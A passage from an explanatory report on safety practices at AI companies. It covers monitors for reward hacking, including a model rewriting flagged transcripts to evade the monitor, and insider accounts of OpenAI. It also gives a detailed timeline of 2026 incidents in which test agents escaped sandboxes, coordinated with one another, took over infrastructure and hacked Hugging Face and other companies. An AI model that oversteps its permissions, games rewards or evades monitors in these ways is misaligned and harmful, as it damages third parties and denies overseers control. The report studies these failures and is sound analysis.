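French-Owen thought that such problems exist everywhere and get worse when a company grows very quickly, as this one had, from about 1,000 people to more than 3,000 in a year. He considered them solvable and credited internal teams with working hard on them. He worked on a product, so his account is weaker evidence about the code that trains models.

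### When AI writes the code

AI now writes much of the code at these companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. That figure doesn't measure how carefully anyone read the code.

Review can become the weak point even if AI writes code as well as people do. Suppose 2% of changes are faulty, and reviewers have time to check 100 changes a week and catch 80% of the faults in those. A team that writes 100 changes a week lets 0.4 faults through. If AI helps the team write 300 changes of the same quality, six will be faulty. Reviewers will catch 1.6 of these on average, and 4.4 will get through, 11 times as many as before. To keep the number at 0.4 with the same reviewers, the AI would have to make faults about one-eleventh as often as people did.

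*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked code reviews in open-source projects at 224 organisations that develop AI. By the end of the study, at least 17% of proposed changes showed traces of AI authorship. In a typical quarter, people reviewed those changes about eight percentage points less often than others. But the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so it may have come from a few prolific people rather than from AI use itself. The review rate fell below 30% for contributors the study classes as fleet operators, who apparently run many agents at once.

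Review rates don't measure how many defects code contains, and companies may check their private code more carefully than their public projects. DORA found that AI use is associated with more unstable releases, which is closer to a measure of harm but doesn't cover training faults. The evidence therefore suggests that AI-written code strains review, but it doesn't show how many training errors such code has caused.

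More human review can't be the whole remedy. In early 2025, OpenAI called it impractical, if not impossible, for a person to check 10,000 lines of complex code written by a better programmer. AI reviewers can handle that volume, and OpenAI's automatic scan for exposed reasoning shows how valuable they can be when told what to look for. But they also have biases. Anthropic had its models grade an AI agent's conduct and sometimes told them that the agent was Claude. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 gave measurably higher scores when told this, though the difference was under 0.2 points out of ten for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

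Redwood worries that AIs doing development work will do well on whatever their training checks and overlook problems nobody checked for, such as exposed reasoning. If so, AIs should be more reliable at writing tests for known faults, which adds protection, than at building new training environments, each of which is another place where an unknown fault could occur.

### Throwaway code and the gates around it

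Researchers can reasonably defend messy code, since most experiments fail and tidying code that nobody will run again wastes time. If a team tries 100 ideas, five succeed, and the code for each idea takes a week to clean up, then cleaning up only the successes takes five weeks instead of 100. Sculley and colleagues accept that teams often have sound strategic reasons to take on technical debt.

They also point out that the defence can fail, because teams under time pressure are tempted to use a prototype as the finished system and results from small trials rarely hold at full scale. Throwaway code is therefore safe only if it has to pass a check before anything important depends on it. The errors above suggest five places for such checks.

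- When an experiment joins the shared training code, someone other than its writer should review both the code and its settings.
- Before a task enters the training mix, a check should establish that the task is possible, that the grader rewards what the instructions ask for, and that it can't see the model's reasoning. Anthropic checks environments before training and has fixed numerous problems this way, but it has not measured how many it misses and knows that some got through.
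- During the run, monitors should look for reward hacking and be able to trigger a halt.
- Before staff use the model, someone should review how it behaves. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* draws attention to a 24-hour review that Anthropic introduced for this stage.
- Before the model's output trains or grades another model, the developer should know about any faults that could carry over.

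In Anthropic's tests of the monitoring gate, the monitor caught about 90% of a set of realistic reward hacks often enough to rate them as severe. It did less well on subtle ones, such as a model stating a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepts it. To make the cheating harder to spot, Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite the transcripts that the monitor reliably caught. After one attempt, all of them still counted as severe. When the model could see the monitor's reasoning and make up to 50 attempts, about 40% no longer counted as severe.

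Anthropic does not train its models against the monitor, so it considers the second test unrealistically harsh. But the result shows why such training is unwise. A developer that penalised every flagged episode would be doing much the same on a huge scale, and might end up with a model that cheats in ways the monitor can't detect. Anthropic therefore treats a flag as a reason to find and fix the cause, such as a fault in the task.

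Even good checks miss some problems. Anthropic's monitoring during training had found behaviour loosely similar to what Mythos Preview later did, but nobody knew how it would carry over to real work. The company admitted that it had not been aware of the level of risk when it first used the model internally. The most worrying behaviour appeared during that early use, not in Anthropic's tests, which supports OpenAI's claim that some faults appear only in practice.

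Anthropic responded by adding training tasks that penalised the model for exceeding its permissions. It made these tasks unlike its safety tests so that a better test result would still reflect a real change in behaviour. This is slower than training on the test the model failed, and finding the cause of a subtle problem can take even longer. Anthropic needed several months to develop a remedy for agents that resorted to blackmail.

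## How speed and caution are weighed inside AI companies

Checks on training catch errors only if someone has the time to run them and the authority to delay a launch when a check fails. Outsiders can rarely see whether anyone has both, so most of what the public knows comes from people who have worked at the companies.

An insider who speaks up can establish that a test got only a week or that a warning reached a manager. One person's account can't show how often this happens in a company of thousands, or whether a slower launch would have gone better. People who speak up also tend to be unusually angry or proud, while colleagues who saw nothing remarkable keep quiet.

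### An engineer's view of OpenAI

Calvin French-Owen, who had earlier founded the software company Segment, worked on OpenAI's products for about a year. He wrote *Reflections on OpenAI* three weeks after leaving in mid-2025, and he had no quarrel with the company. When he arrived, he asked about the plan for the next quarter and was told "this doesn't exist", though one existed by the time he left. Three or four prototypes of Codex were circulating before the company decided to launch one. The head of Codex told him to think of each researcher as a "mini-executive".

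Many of OpenAI's engineers came from Meta, and much of the infrastructure reminded French-Owen of Meta's. The habits that Facebook made famous therefore reached OpenAI partly through the people it hired. French-Owen admired the results, such as when his team needed experienced ChatGPT engineers to meet its launch date and two joined the day after it asked.

He found that OpenAI's staff were more serious than outsiders might expect, because the stakes felt high, and that everyone he met was trying to do the right thing. He also thought the company did more safety work than its critics suggest. Most of it dealt with practical harms, though some people worked on what he called theoretical risks, such as power-seeking models or an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. OpenAI published little of this work, and he thought it should publish more.

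French-Owen saw OpenAI from the product side and left a year before its agents broke into Hugging Face. His distinction between practical and theoretical risks has not held up well, because in 2025 many engineers would probably have called an agent escaping its sandbox a theoretical risk.

He remarked in passing that research usually gets done when a problem captures a researcher's interest, and that a problem people consider boring or solved probably won't get worked on. This may matter more than his general verdict, because a company like this can employ many conscientious safety researchers and still leave dull jobs undone, such as making sure that no grader can read a model's reasoning.

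French-Owen also warned against reading too much into resignations. He attributed about 70% of leaders' departures to the company's growth, which had given nearly everyone in charge a very different job within two or three years. That is only his impression, and some leaders have given other reasons.

### Leike's resignation and the week of GPT-4o tests

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to its Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever. Leike resigned in May 2024, within days of the launch of GPT-4o, and explained why on X. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time, and that safety culture and processes had taken a backseat to "shiny products." He also said his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed.

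Leike's team competed with product teams for chips, so he knew better than most how the company's leaders ranked safety research. This also gave him a grievance, and he soon joined Anthropic, a competitor. But Altman conceded part of the criticism, replying that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

The GPT-4o launch is a more specific case for judging what Leike said. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the model's tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the launch date. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. The tests were the first major use of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had adopted five months earlier. A company spokesperson said that OpenAI had not cut corners but that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the preparedness team told the newspaper that a week was enough to finish the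 tests but that this was not the best way to do them.

OpenAI accepted that the tests had taken a week but denied that this made the launch unsafe. The results it published in August support its decision, since it rated the model's overall risk as medium, which the framework allowed. But the schedule weakened the tests, because if they had gone badly, someone would have had to cancel a major launch at a few days' notice, on evidence that nobody had had time to double-check.

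### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that short testing periods had become normal at OpenAI. Staff and outside groups had just days to test some new models, when they had once had months. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one of them said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI answered that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, thought the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

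Both claims can be put into numbers. Suppose a dangerous ability takes two months of testing to find on average, and testers are equally likely to stumble on it at any moment. Their chance of finding it within t weeks is

1 − e^(−t/8.7),

because two months is about 8.7 weeks. Six months of testing would find it 95% of the time and one week 11% of the time. If automation made testers ten times as fast, a week's work would find it 68% of the time. To match the old six months, automation would have to make them 26 times as fast.

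A speed-up of that size is possible for some tests. A program can put thousands of prepared questions to a model overnight, which quickly shows whether it has an ability that testers already thought to look for. Finding unexpected abilities takes people exploring the model, and that work doesn't get much faster. About two weeks after the Financial Times report, OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o. Its testers had sensed the fault when they tried the model by hand, but its prepared tests had missed it.

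OpenAI has since given at least one model more time. It held GPT-6 Astra back for nearly four weeks in August 2026, but outside testers still could not say whether it was safe. More weeks of the same tests might not have helped them much, since the model often recognised that it was being tested.

People also disagree about who at OpenAI is now responsible for saying no on safety grounds. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026, weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. Senior staff in existing teams took over biological and cyber risks. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said its research leaders for these risks all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety, but it did not dispute the new arrangement. OpenAI had earlier dissolved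 its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams.

The Next Web also gives a decent argument for the change. A central risk team can become a place where people file warnings instead of acting on them, and specialists who work beside the engineers may notice more. The drawback is that no single team sees all the risks together, and the people who judge them now work in the teams that ship the product. Astra's delay in August came after the change, so OpenAI could still stop a launch. Leike told the Financial Times that OpenAI was still putting shiny products before safety, but he had left two years earlier and was working for a rival.

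### xAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic

OpenAI's staff have complained about other companies too. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist working on safety at OpenAI, wrote on X that xAI's handling of safety was "completely irresponsible". He said he had hesitated to post because he worked for a competitor. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, responded to such criticism by saying the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a model card in August, about six weeks after the launch.

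If Hendrycks was right, xAI had done at least some testing but had not published the results. This is a smaller fault than not testing, but outsiders can't tell the two apart until a company publishes its results. OpenAI was not entirely consistent about publishing either, having released GPT-4.1 without a system card that April, saying it was not a frontier model.

Grok's public failures are better evidence of how xAI works. In May 2025 the chatbot began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's standing instructions that had bypassed its review process, and promised extra checks and round-the-clock monitoring. In July, the day before Grok 4 came out, another change led Grok to praise Hitler on X. xAI apologised and said the faulty code had been live for 16 hours.

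xAI reacted properly both times by move-fast norms, since it found the cause, removed it and apologised. But the July failure came less than two months after xAI had promised closer checks on the same kind of change. The chatbot also posted in public for 16 hours before somebody stopped it, which is a long time.

Google has a more cautious reputation. French-Owen thought it clearly lacked OpenAI's ability to change direction quickly, and associated it with rock-solid infrastructure. Yet in March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its strongest model, to the public weeks before publishing a model card. Google explained that the release was experimental, but that label means little to someone using the model for real work. Google's lapse, like xAI's, concerned when it published its results, and does not suggest that Google skipped its tests.

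At Meta, the pressure to move quickly has affected risk reviews. In May 2025 NPR reported that the company planned to have AI carry out up to 90% of its risk reviews of changes to products such as Instagram. Meta said that people would still handle new and complex questions and that AI would decide only low-risk cases. The plan is sensible if the system that sorts the cases is good at recognising risky ones, but otherwise the most dangerous changes may never reach a person.

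Good intentions don't seem to remove the pressure to compromise, even at Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI largely over safety. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research there, resigned in February 2026. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, and that people at the company constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. He didn't mention a specific launch or decision, so his letter isn't evidence about any particular model.

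Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but chose not to release it, partly for fear of speeding up an AI race. That caution lost it a real advantage, as OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and won most of the public's attention.

### Models that companies held back

Two companies held back models in 2026. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), to build it into ChatGPT and Codex. The announcement came a day before the company's annual developer conference, a natural place to present a new model.

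Jain said that every decision about safety and alignment involves a trade-off, and GPT-6.1 Astra is an example. The model was meant to finish harder tasks with less help. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between making a model more persistent when work gets difficult and keeping it from taking unauthorised actions. In tests, the model overstepped its instructions and sometimes relied on outside tools when that was unsafe. The persistence that would have made it commercially valuable was thus closely tied to the behaviour that led OpenAI to pause its release.

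OpenAI systematically measured how well GPT-6.1 Astra stayed within its instructions and reported back, compared the results with the previous model's, and based its decision on Astra's worse score. The case shows that OpenAI will stop when test results are bad. Stopping on a hunch is harder, and OpenAI failed to do so with GPT-4o.

Jain said that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. This suggests that a model that falls short can remain in use inside the company, where staff may give it wider access than a customer would. According to Mint, the agent that got past its internet restrictions in training on 20 September was running on a different model from GPT-6.1 Astra. Neither a high bar for release nor shelving Astra would have prevented that incident.

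In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026), an editor and writer at the newsletter Transformer, gave OpenAI "a fair bit of credit" but objected that a private company should not decide whether the public gets a potentially dangerous product. His objection holds even if OpenAI chose correctly, because nothing obliges it to choose the same way next time, when a rival may have just released something better.

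Meta offers a second example. ETV Bharat reported in September 2026 that Mark Zuckerberg had said Meta delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. He used the delay to suggest that the industry doesn't need to slow down together because companies can make such decisions themselves. The two cases show that companies sometimes delay models over such concerns, but not how often, because companies rarely announce the models they worried about and released anyway.

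### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Decisions like these depend on employees who are willing to report bad news. OpenAI fired three people whose jobs included doing so on 1 October 2026, the date given in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Tomek Korbak studied how well people can follow a model's reasoning and was the technical contact for METR, the outside research organisation that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Mikita Balesni worked on alignment tests and helped with the investigation. Jasmine Wang co-led OpenAI's safety case programme.

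The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times ran as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September the technology site The Information claimed that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak, and its security staff asked three researchers to unlock their personal phones. They found that some had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. A week later OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings.

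OpenAI says the employees it fired broke clear policies on sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. It told NPR, in a report carried by KJZZ as *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, that each had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with outside evaluators. It also cited a "pattern of misconduct" without giving details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

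The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak says OpenAI gave him its reason only by telephone or in person. Wang says OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email, which had stayed in her inbox after she asked the IT department to remove it. She says she opened one sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. OpenAI says it had no problem with the access itself, but what it did object to is unclear.

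Outsiders can't tell who is right. Mowshowitz acknowledges that OpenAI may have good legal reasons for saying little, but he reports that most outside commentators believed the researchers. The commentators remembered Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in April 2024 over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless document with three outside researchers.

Some of the record supports OpenAI's claim that it tolerates dissent, since employees had criticized the company earlier, apparently without being punished. Korbak had written publicly that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Balesni had posted, while working there, that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed the July petition to slow AI development, and Altman later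 endorsed the idea.

The rules for talking to outside experts seem to have been much less clear than the rules for complaining on X. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing a proposal to keep models' reasoning readable. Korbak and his colleagues say OpenAI was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while the work was under way. OpenAI says it had not approved Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. If three specialists whose work involved outside contacts misjudged the limits, or if OpenAI changed the limits, other employees will probably stay well within what they think is allowed.

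The firings can discourage employees from raising concerns even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Suppose three employees notice the same fault in a test, and each independently has a 40% chance of raising it with an outside evaluator. The chance that at least one raises it is 78%. If the firings cut each person's chance to 10%, the combined chance falls to 27%. The three fired employees say former colleagues have told them they are now afraid to speak to outsiders or raise concerns. Those colleagues are a small and probably sympathetic sample, but fear is hard to measure in any other way.

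The dispute also shows how commercial secrets and safety concerns can overlap. The researchers wanted companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. Whether people can read a model's reasoning depends on its architecture, the internal design that companies guard most closely. During the Hugging Face investigation, Korbak worried that METR would get too little access, while Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property. In October, Anthropic agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" but told its own employees not to share model architectures with them. Evaluators with such access may therefore still be unable to ask about the architectural change that worries safety staff most.

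The three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside auditors access, preserve its ability to monitor models, and set out how staff may work with outside groups. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) covers the company's public defence of the firings on 9 October. In an internal memo, a research leader said the company strongly agreed with the recommendations. Later that month OpenAI described a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood worked inside the company, though METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

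Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that 20 House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October, asking him to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired others for raising concerns or talking to safety groups, and cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives about weak monitoring months before the Hugging Face break-in.

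In its lawsuit of 16 November, California alleges that OpenAI continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak, and that it broke its own internal policies (California Attorney General, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). No court has tested these claims. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). He may be right about the other labs, but a shared problem could equally mean that the whole industry is rushing.

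Altman and his chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have defended wide release by comparing AI to cars, which society made safer with seat belts, better roads and traffic laws without stopping people from driving. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports this comparison alongside the state's case, which concerns models that OpenAI was still testing. Unlike drivers, who choose to get into a car, Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test. The claim that OpenAI broke its own policies is easier to test than any claim about culture, because a court can order the company to produce the policies and the records of what its staff did.

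## When test agents reached real systems in 2026

On 26 August 2026 OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the break-in at Hugging Face. Its detailed log of events lets outsiders compare what OpenAI's staff knew on a given day with what they decided, whereas much of the argument about the company's culture depends on what people remember or allege.

The agents were taking the cybersecurity test ExploitGym with some safeguards switched off. Agents that got stuck left their test environment, reached the internet and looked for the answers, eventually searching Hugging Face's private systems. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, did some of it.

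OpenAI's technical report gives the following sequence.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet from training tasks meant to have no access | A team noticed at about this time |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator rights over a shared internal service | Investigated an alert and let the test run continue |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Found the compromise, rebuilt the service and closed the known holes |
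| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again | Resumed cyber tests |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 16–17 July | Continued to attack OpenAI's own network | Asked Hugging Face whether the attack it had just disclosed affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | Stopped the tests and realised that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face |

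### A sighting in May and an alert in June

In May, agents that should have been working alone began leaving notes for one another in the shared service. By 26 May some had also used it to reach the internet, and a team at OpenAI saw both behaviors. In unrelated research that day, agents used strangers' login tokens they had found online to set up a repository on Hugging Face itself, more than six weeks before the break-in. OpenAI does not mention stopping any runs, and agents were still exchanging messages in mid-June.

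Someone with a security mindset would conclude that the sealed environment wasn't sealed, and that every test relying on it was less safe than its designers thought. An engineer used to fixing problems as they come up would see an oddity in a research run that had hurt nobody. Stopping all the affected tests would have been expensive, but telling the people responsible for security would have taken one email. Yet the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know that the message board existed or why it mattered.

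On 27 June, the day after agents took over the shared service, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the service to pass messages and get further into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

There is a decent case for that advice. A hacking test ought to produce activity that looks like hacking, so most of its alarms are probably false. Stopping is worthwhile if

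p × L > c,

where p is the chance that the alarm is serious, L is the loss if it is and the test continues, and c is the cost of stopping. Suppose stopping would have cost OpenAI one day. The break-in led to a two-week pause in part of its training, so, counting only that pause, stopping pays if p is above 1/14, or about 7%. If one alarm in a hundred is serious, letting the run continue is the right decision.

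But by then the responders had found agents using the service to get around the network, so the alarm was no longer unexplained, and the chance of something serious was surely well above one in a hundred. L was also larger than 14 days of one test, because the later pause stopped far more than that and the calculation leaves out Hugging Face's losses. Knowing which test had set off the alarm seems to have reassured people, although it didn't show that the test was contained.

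### Three days in July

The agents' activity overwhelmed the shared service, which failed late on 4 July. The next day, responders found a permanent account that nobody had authorised and other signs that agents had full control of the service. They took it offline, rebuilt it, removed a login that the agents had shared, and blocked the routes they had used. On 6 July OpenAI told the supplier about the flaw. By the standards of ordinary software, it was good work to find the cause, block the agents' access and warn the supplier within two days.

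Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight (UTC) on 8 July, agents reached the internet again, through a different flaw.

The repairs closed the known holes. A security specialist would also have asked what else the agents could find, since they had been searching for weeks. The logs already held a clue that the attempts had continued. On 6 July, somebody or something tried three times to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service and failed.

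OpenAI adopted a more thorough remedy on 20 July, when it cut the research sandboxes off from the shared service and initially denied them all outside network access. It could probably have done so on 5 July, though only by halting research that needed the service. Resuming the tests on 7 July is the hardest of these decisions to defend, because by then OpenAI had proof that its agents could take over its infrastructure. CyberScoop also stresses that OpenAI took the service offline only after it had failed, a week after the first alert.

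The leaders dealing with the outage made that decision without knowing about the message board, which one team had seen in late May and the responders of 27 June had also seen. The small, independent groups that French-Owen described at OpenAI can move quickly, but they may be poor at passing on a worrying observation when nobody is responsible for acting on it.

### Learning of the break-in from the victim

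From 11 to 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four of its private code repositories. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that autonomous AI agents had attacked it. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI then got in touch, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

OpenAI had discovered less than two weeks earlier that its own agents had taken over an internal service during a hacking test. Someone in the habit of suspecting their own systems would have searched the test logs that afternoon. Instead, the agents continued for three more days and reached OpenAI's research cluster, where they set off an alert on 19 July. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen logins that OpenAI's responders had found. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them in its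 own response to the attack, and the two companies realised they were investigating the same incident. If the agents had left OpenAI's network alone, the company might have taken much longer to find out.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July and placed its review under the oversight of the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee. Staff reported on 23 July that they had stopped all work involving the research model's family, but on 29 July they found another copy still in use.

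### The warnings and the criticism

The best evidence that haste contributed comes from The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Months before the break-in, two employees emailed executives, worried that the newest models were poorly monitored during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said no extra security followed. Times reporters saw the messages, which makes this stronger evidence than recollection, although the newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright.

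OpenAI now thinks that something close to what the two employees asked for would have worked. Its monitors, which read models' reasoning for signs of trouble, already covered many frontier training runs and most internal coding work, but not these tests. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. There were plenty of signs to detect. Some agents refused to join in, and one described the others' activity as "clearly infrastructure hacking".

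The model that did most of the damage had no release date, so the release deadline explains less than it seems to. If haste did harm, it probably did so earlier, when executives decided to postpone better monitoring. Other staff told Wired that the rush to ship was to blame, and Boaz Barak, the OpenAI safety researcher who had criticised xAI, called for a change in his own company's culture.

Outside researchers had similar trouble getting OpenAI's attention. In July the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into the company's systems. According to The New York Times, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, called it "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. One of them, Mohan Pedhapati, thought OpenAI still had the security practices of a startup, because it relied on other companies'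 software for critical systems. The service the agents took over also came from another company. But a service OpenAI had built itself would have had flaws too, and fewer people would have been looking for them.

These stories show that OpenAI could be slow to accept bad news about security. They don't show how often it ignored warnings, because employees and researchers who got a prompt answer had no reason to contact a newspaper. OpenAI told the newspaper that it takes security reports seriously, that it acted immediately on the flaws independent researchers raised, and that it needs to move faster.

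### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The test contained impossible tasks, the models were persistent, and messages from other agents drew them away from their goals.

This explanation is weak because none of the three factors was unusual. The impossible tasks were a known risk, and OpenAI had trained the research model to persist. Agents had been leaving one another notes since May, and they built a new message board within about a day of the tests restarting. OpenAI had seen similar persistence in the model that published its work on GitHub. Earlier models stopped when they reached the limits of a sandbox, but that model often kept looking for a way to act outside it. OpenAI had not foreseen how far agents would go by pooling their discoveries, and in that sense the incident was new. The company believes it was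 the first known attack by a group of automated agents acting without authorisation.

OpenAI's other defence is that the agents used previously unknown flaws in an outside supplier's software. That is true of the most important flaws, and no company can patch a flaw nobody knows about. But the environment was secure only if one large, complicated service had no undiscovered flaws, which a security specialist would never assume. The early message board didn't require a flaw, because OpenAI had given the agents a shared login. On 19 July, agents also got further into OpenAI's network with a flaw that was already public.

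A signal that looks obvious with hindsight in August may have been one of dozens on an ordinary weekend in June, and nobody can judge the on-call staff fairly without knowing how many similar alarms had turned out to be harmless. OpenAI seems unsure whether it should have responded earlier. On the same day, it wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in its blog post that they "should have". Its president, Greg Brockman, who made many of the day-to-day decisions about security, has acknowledged that the company underestimated its models' hacking skills, as reported in The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*. That is a better excuse for May than for July, because by July the staff had seen what the models could do.

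Nobody outside OpenAI has examined most of these decisions. METR and Redwood Research wrote 91 pages about the incident, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period began on the day the tests resumed, so the public account of why staff carried on in May and June comes from OpenAI, which says it is still reviewing its response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from OpenAI's account that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

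### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic, Meta and Google have more cautious reputations than OpenAI, but all three disclosed in 2026 that their models had left test environments and attacked other systems without the companies' knowledge. These incidents are evidence against blaming OpenAI's haste for the break-in.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Meta had told one of its models to hack into a fictitious company in a test. A real company had a website with the same name, and the model broke into the real company instead. Irregular, a contractor that helped run the tests, had mistakenly left the model with internet access. Anthropic blamed the same misconfiguration by Irregular for three cases in which its own models hacked outside companies. Irregular says it has fixed the problem and is writing new standards for safe testing.

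Anthropic's and Meta's cases come from one contractor's mistake, so they are not independent evidence against the culture explanation. They do show that different companies had the same weak arrangement. Each ran models with strong hacking skills in a place where one wrong network setting was enough to let them out, and each relied on someone else's assurance that the setting was right. A harmless program that tried to open an outside web page before each test would have exposed the mistake in seconds. The same check would have found nothing at OpenAI, where the environment had no direct internet connection and the agents had to break out.

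The main difference in OpenAI's case is that its staff had more chances to stop. One team saw the agents' odd behaviour, another investigated an alert, and a third found a serious compromise, but the tests still resumed. The known fault at Anthropic and Meta is a setting that nobody checked, though Anthropic's patchy review of transcripts probably delayed the discovery of its breaches. The escapes are therefore weak evidence about any one company's culture, but the decisions of 27 June and 7 July are better evidence about OpenAI's.

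Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and a critic of its safety work, told The New York Times that the problem was "in some sense" specific to OpenAI. He blamed bad security and sloppy training, but added that the other companies were not much better. The newspaper counts about a dozen incidents at OpenAI, the most at any developer. These counts depend on how many tests each company runs and how thoroughly it checks them afterwards. A company that reviews millions of old transcripts, as OpenAI did, will find more incidents than a company that doesn't, so a low count could partly reflect less checking.

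### The first pause and the new rules

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" and moved staff from other work to security, safety and alignment.

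Another reason was that Astra was approaching the Critical level at the time. In Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI insisted that the measures were part of a broader tightening of standards. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that Astra's delay might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber risks. It is therefore hard to tell how much the break-in alone would have changed.

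Under the most important new rule, when a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, the staff on call have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false positive. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The security mindset demands this burden of proof. On 27 June, the run continued because nobody had shown that it was dangerous.

The rule works only if the alert counts as severe and the people who receive it are willing to stop a colleague's experiment in the middle of the night, so OpenAI is writing down which behaviours require escalation, which teams must respond, and who may approve a restart.

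OpenAI now requires monitors to read the reasoning in every training run and evaluation that uses tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For models of Astra's class, this applies to all use with tools. OpenAI is also training its models to stop, or ask for help, when a task is broken. Mowshowitz called its decision to require stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training a "very good admission and change".

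OpenAI's estimate doesn't account for a weakness in monitoring. The company tested its monitors on the July incident after improving their ability to detect the kinds of behaviour involved. The next incident may look different, and the test provides little evidence of how well the monitors would detect it.

### The escape of 20 September

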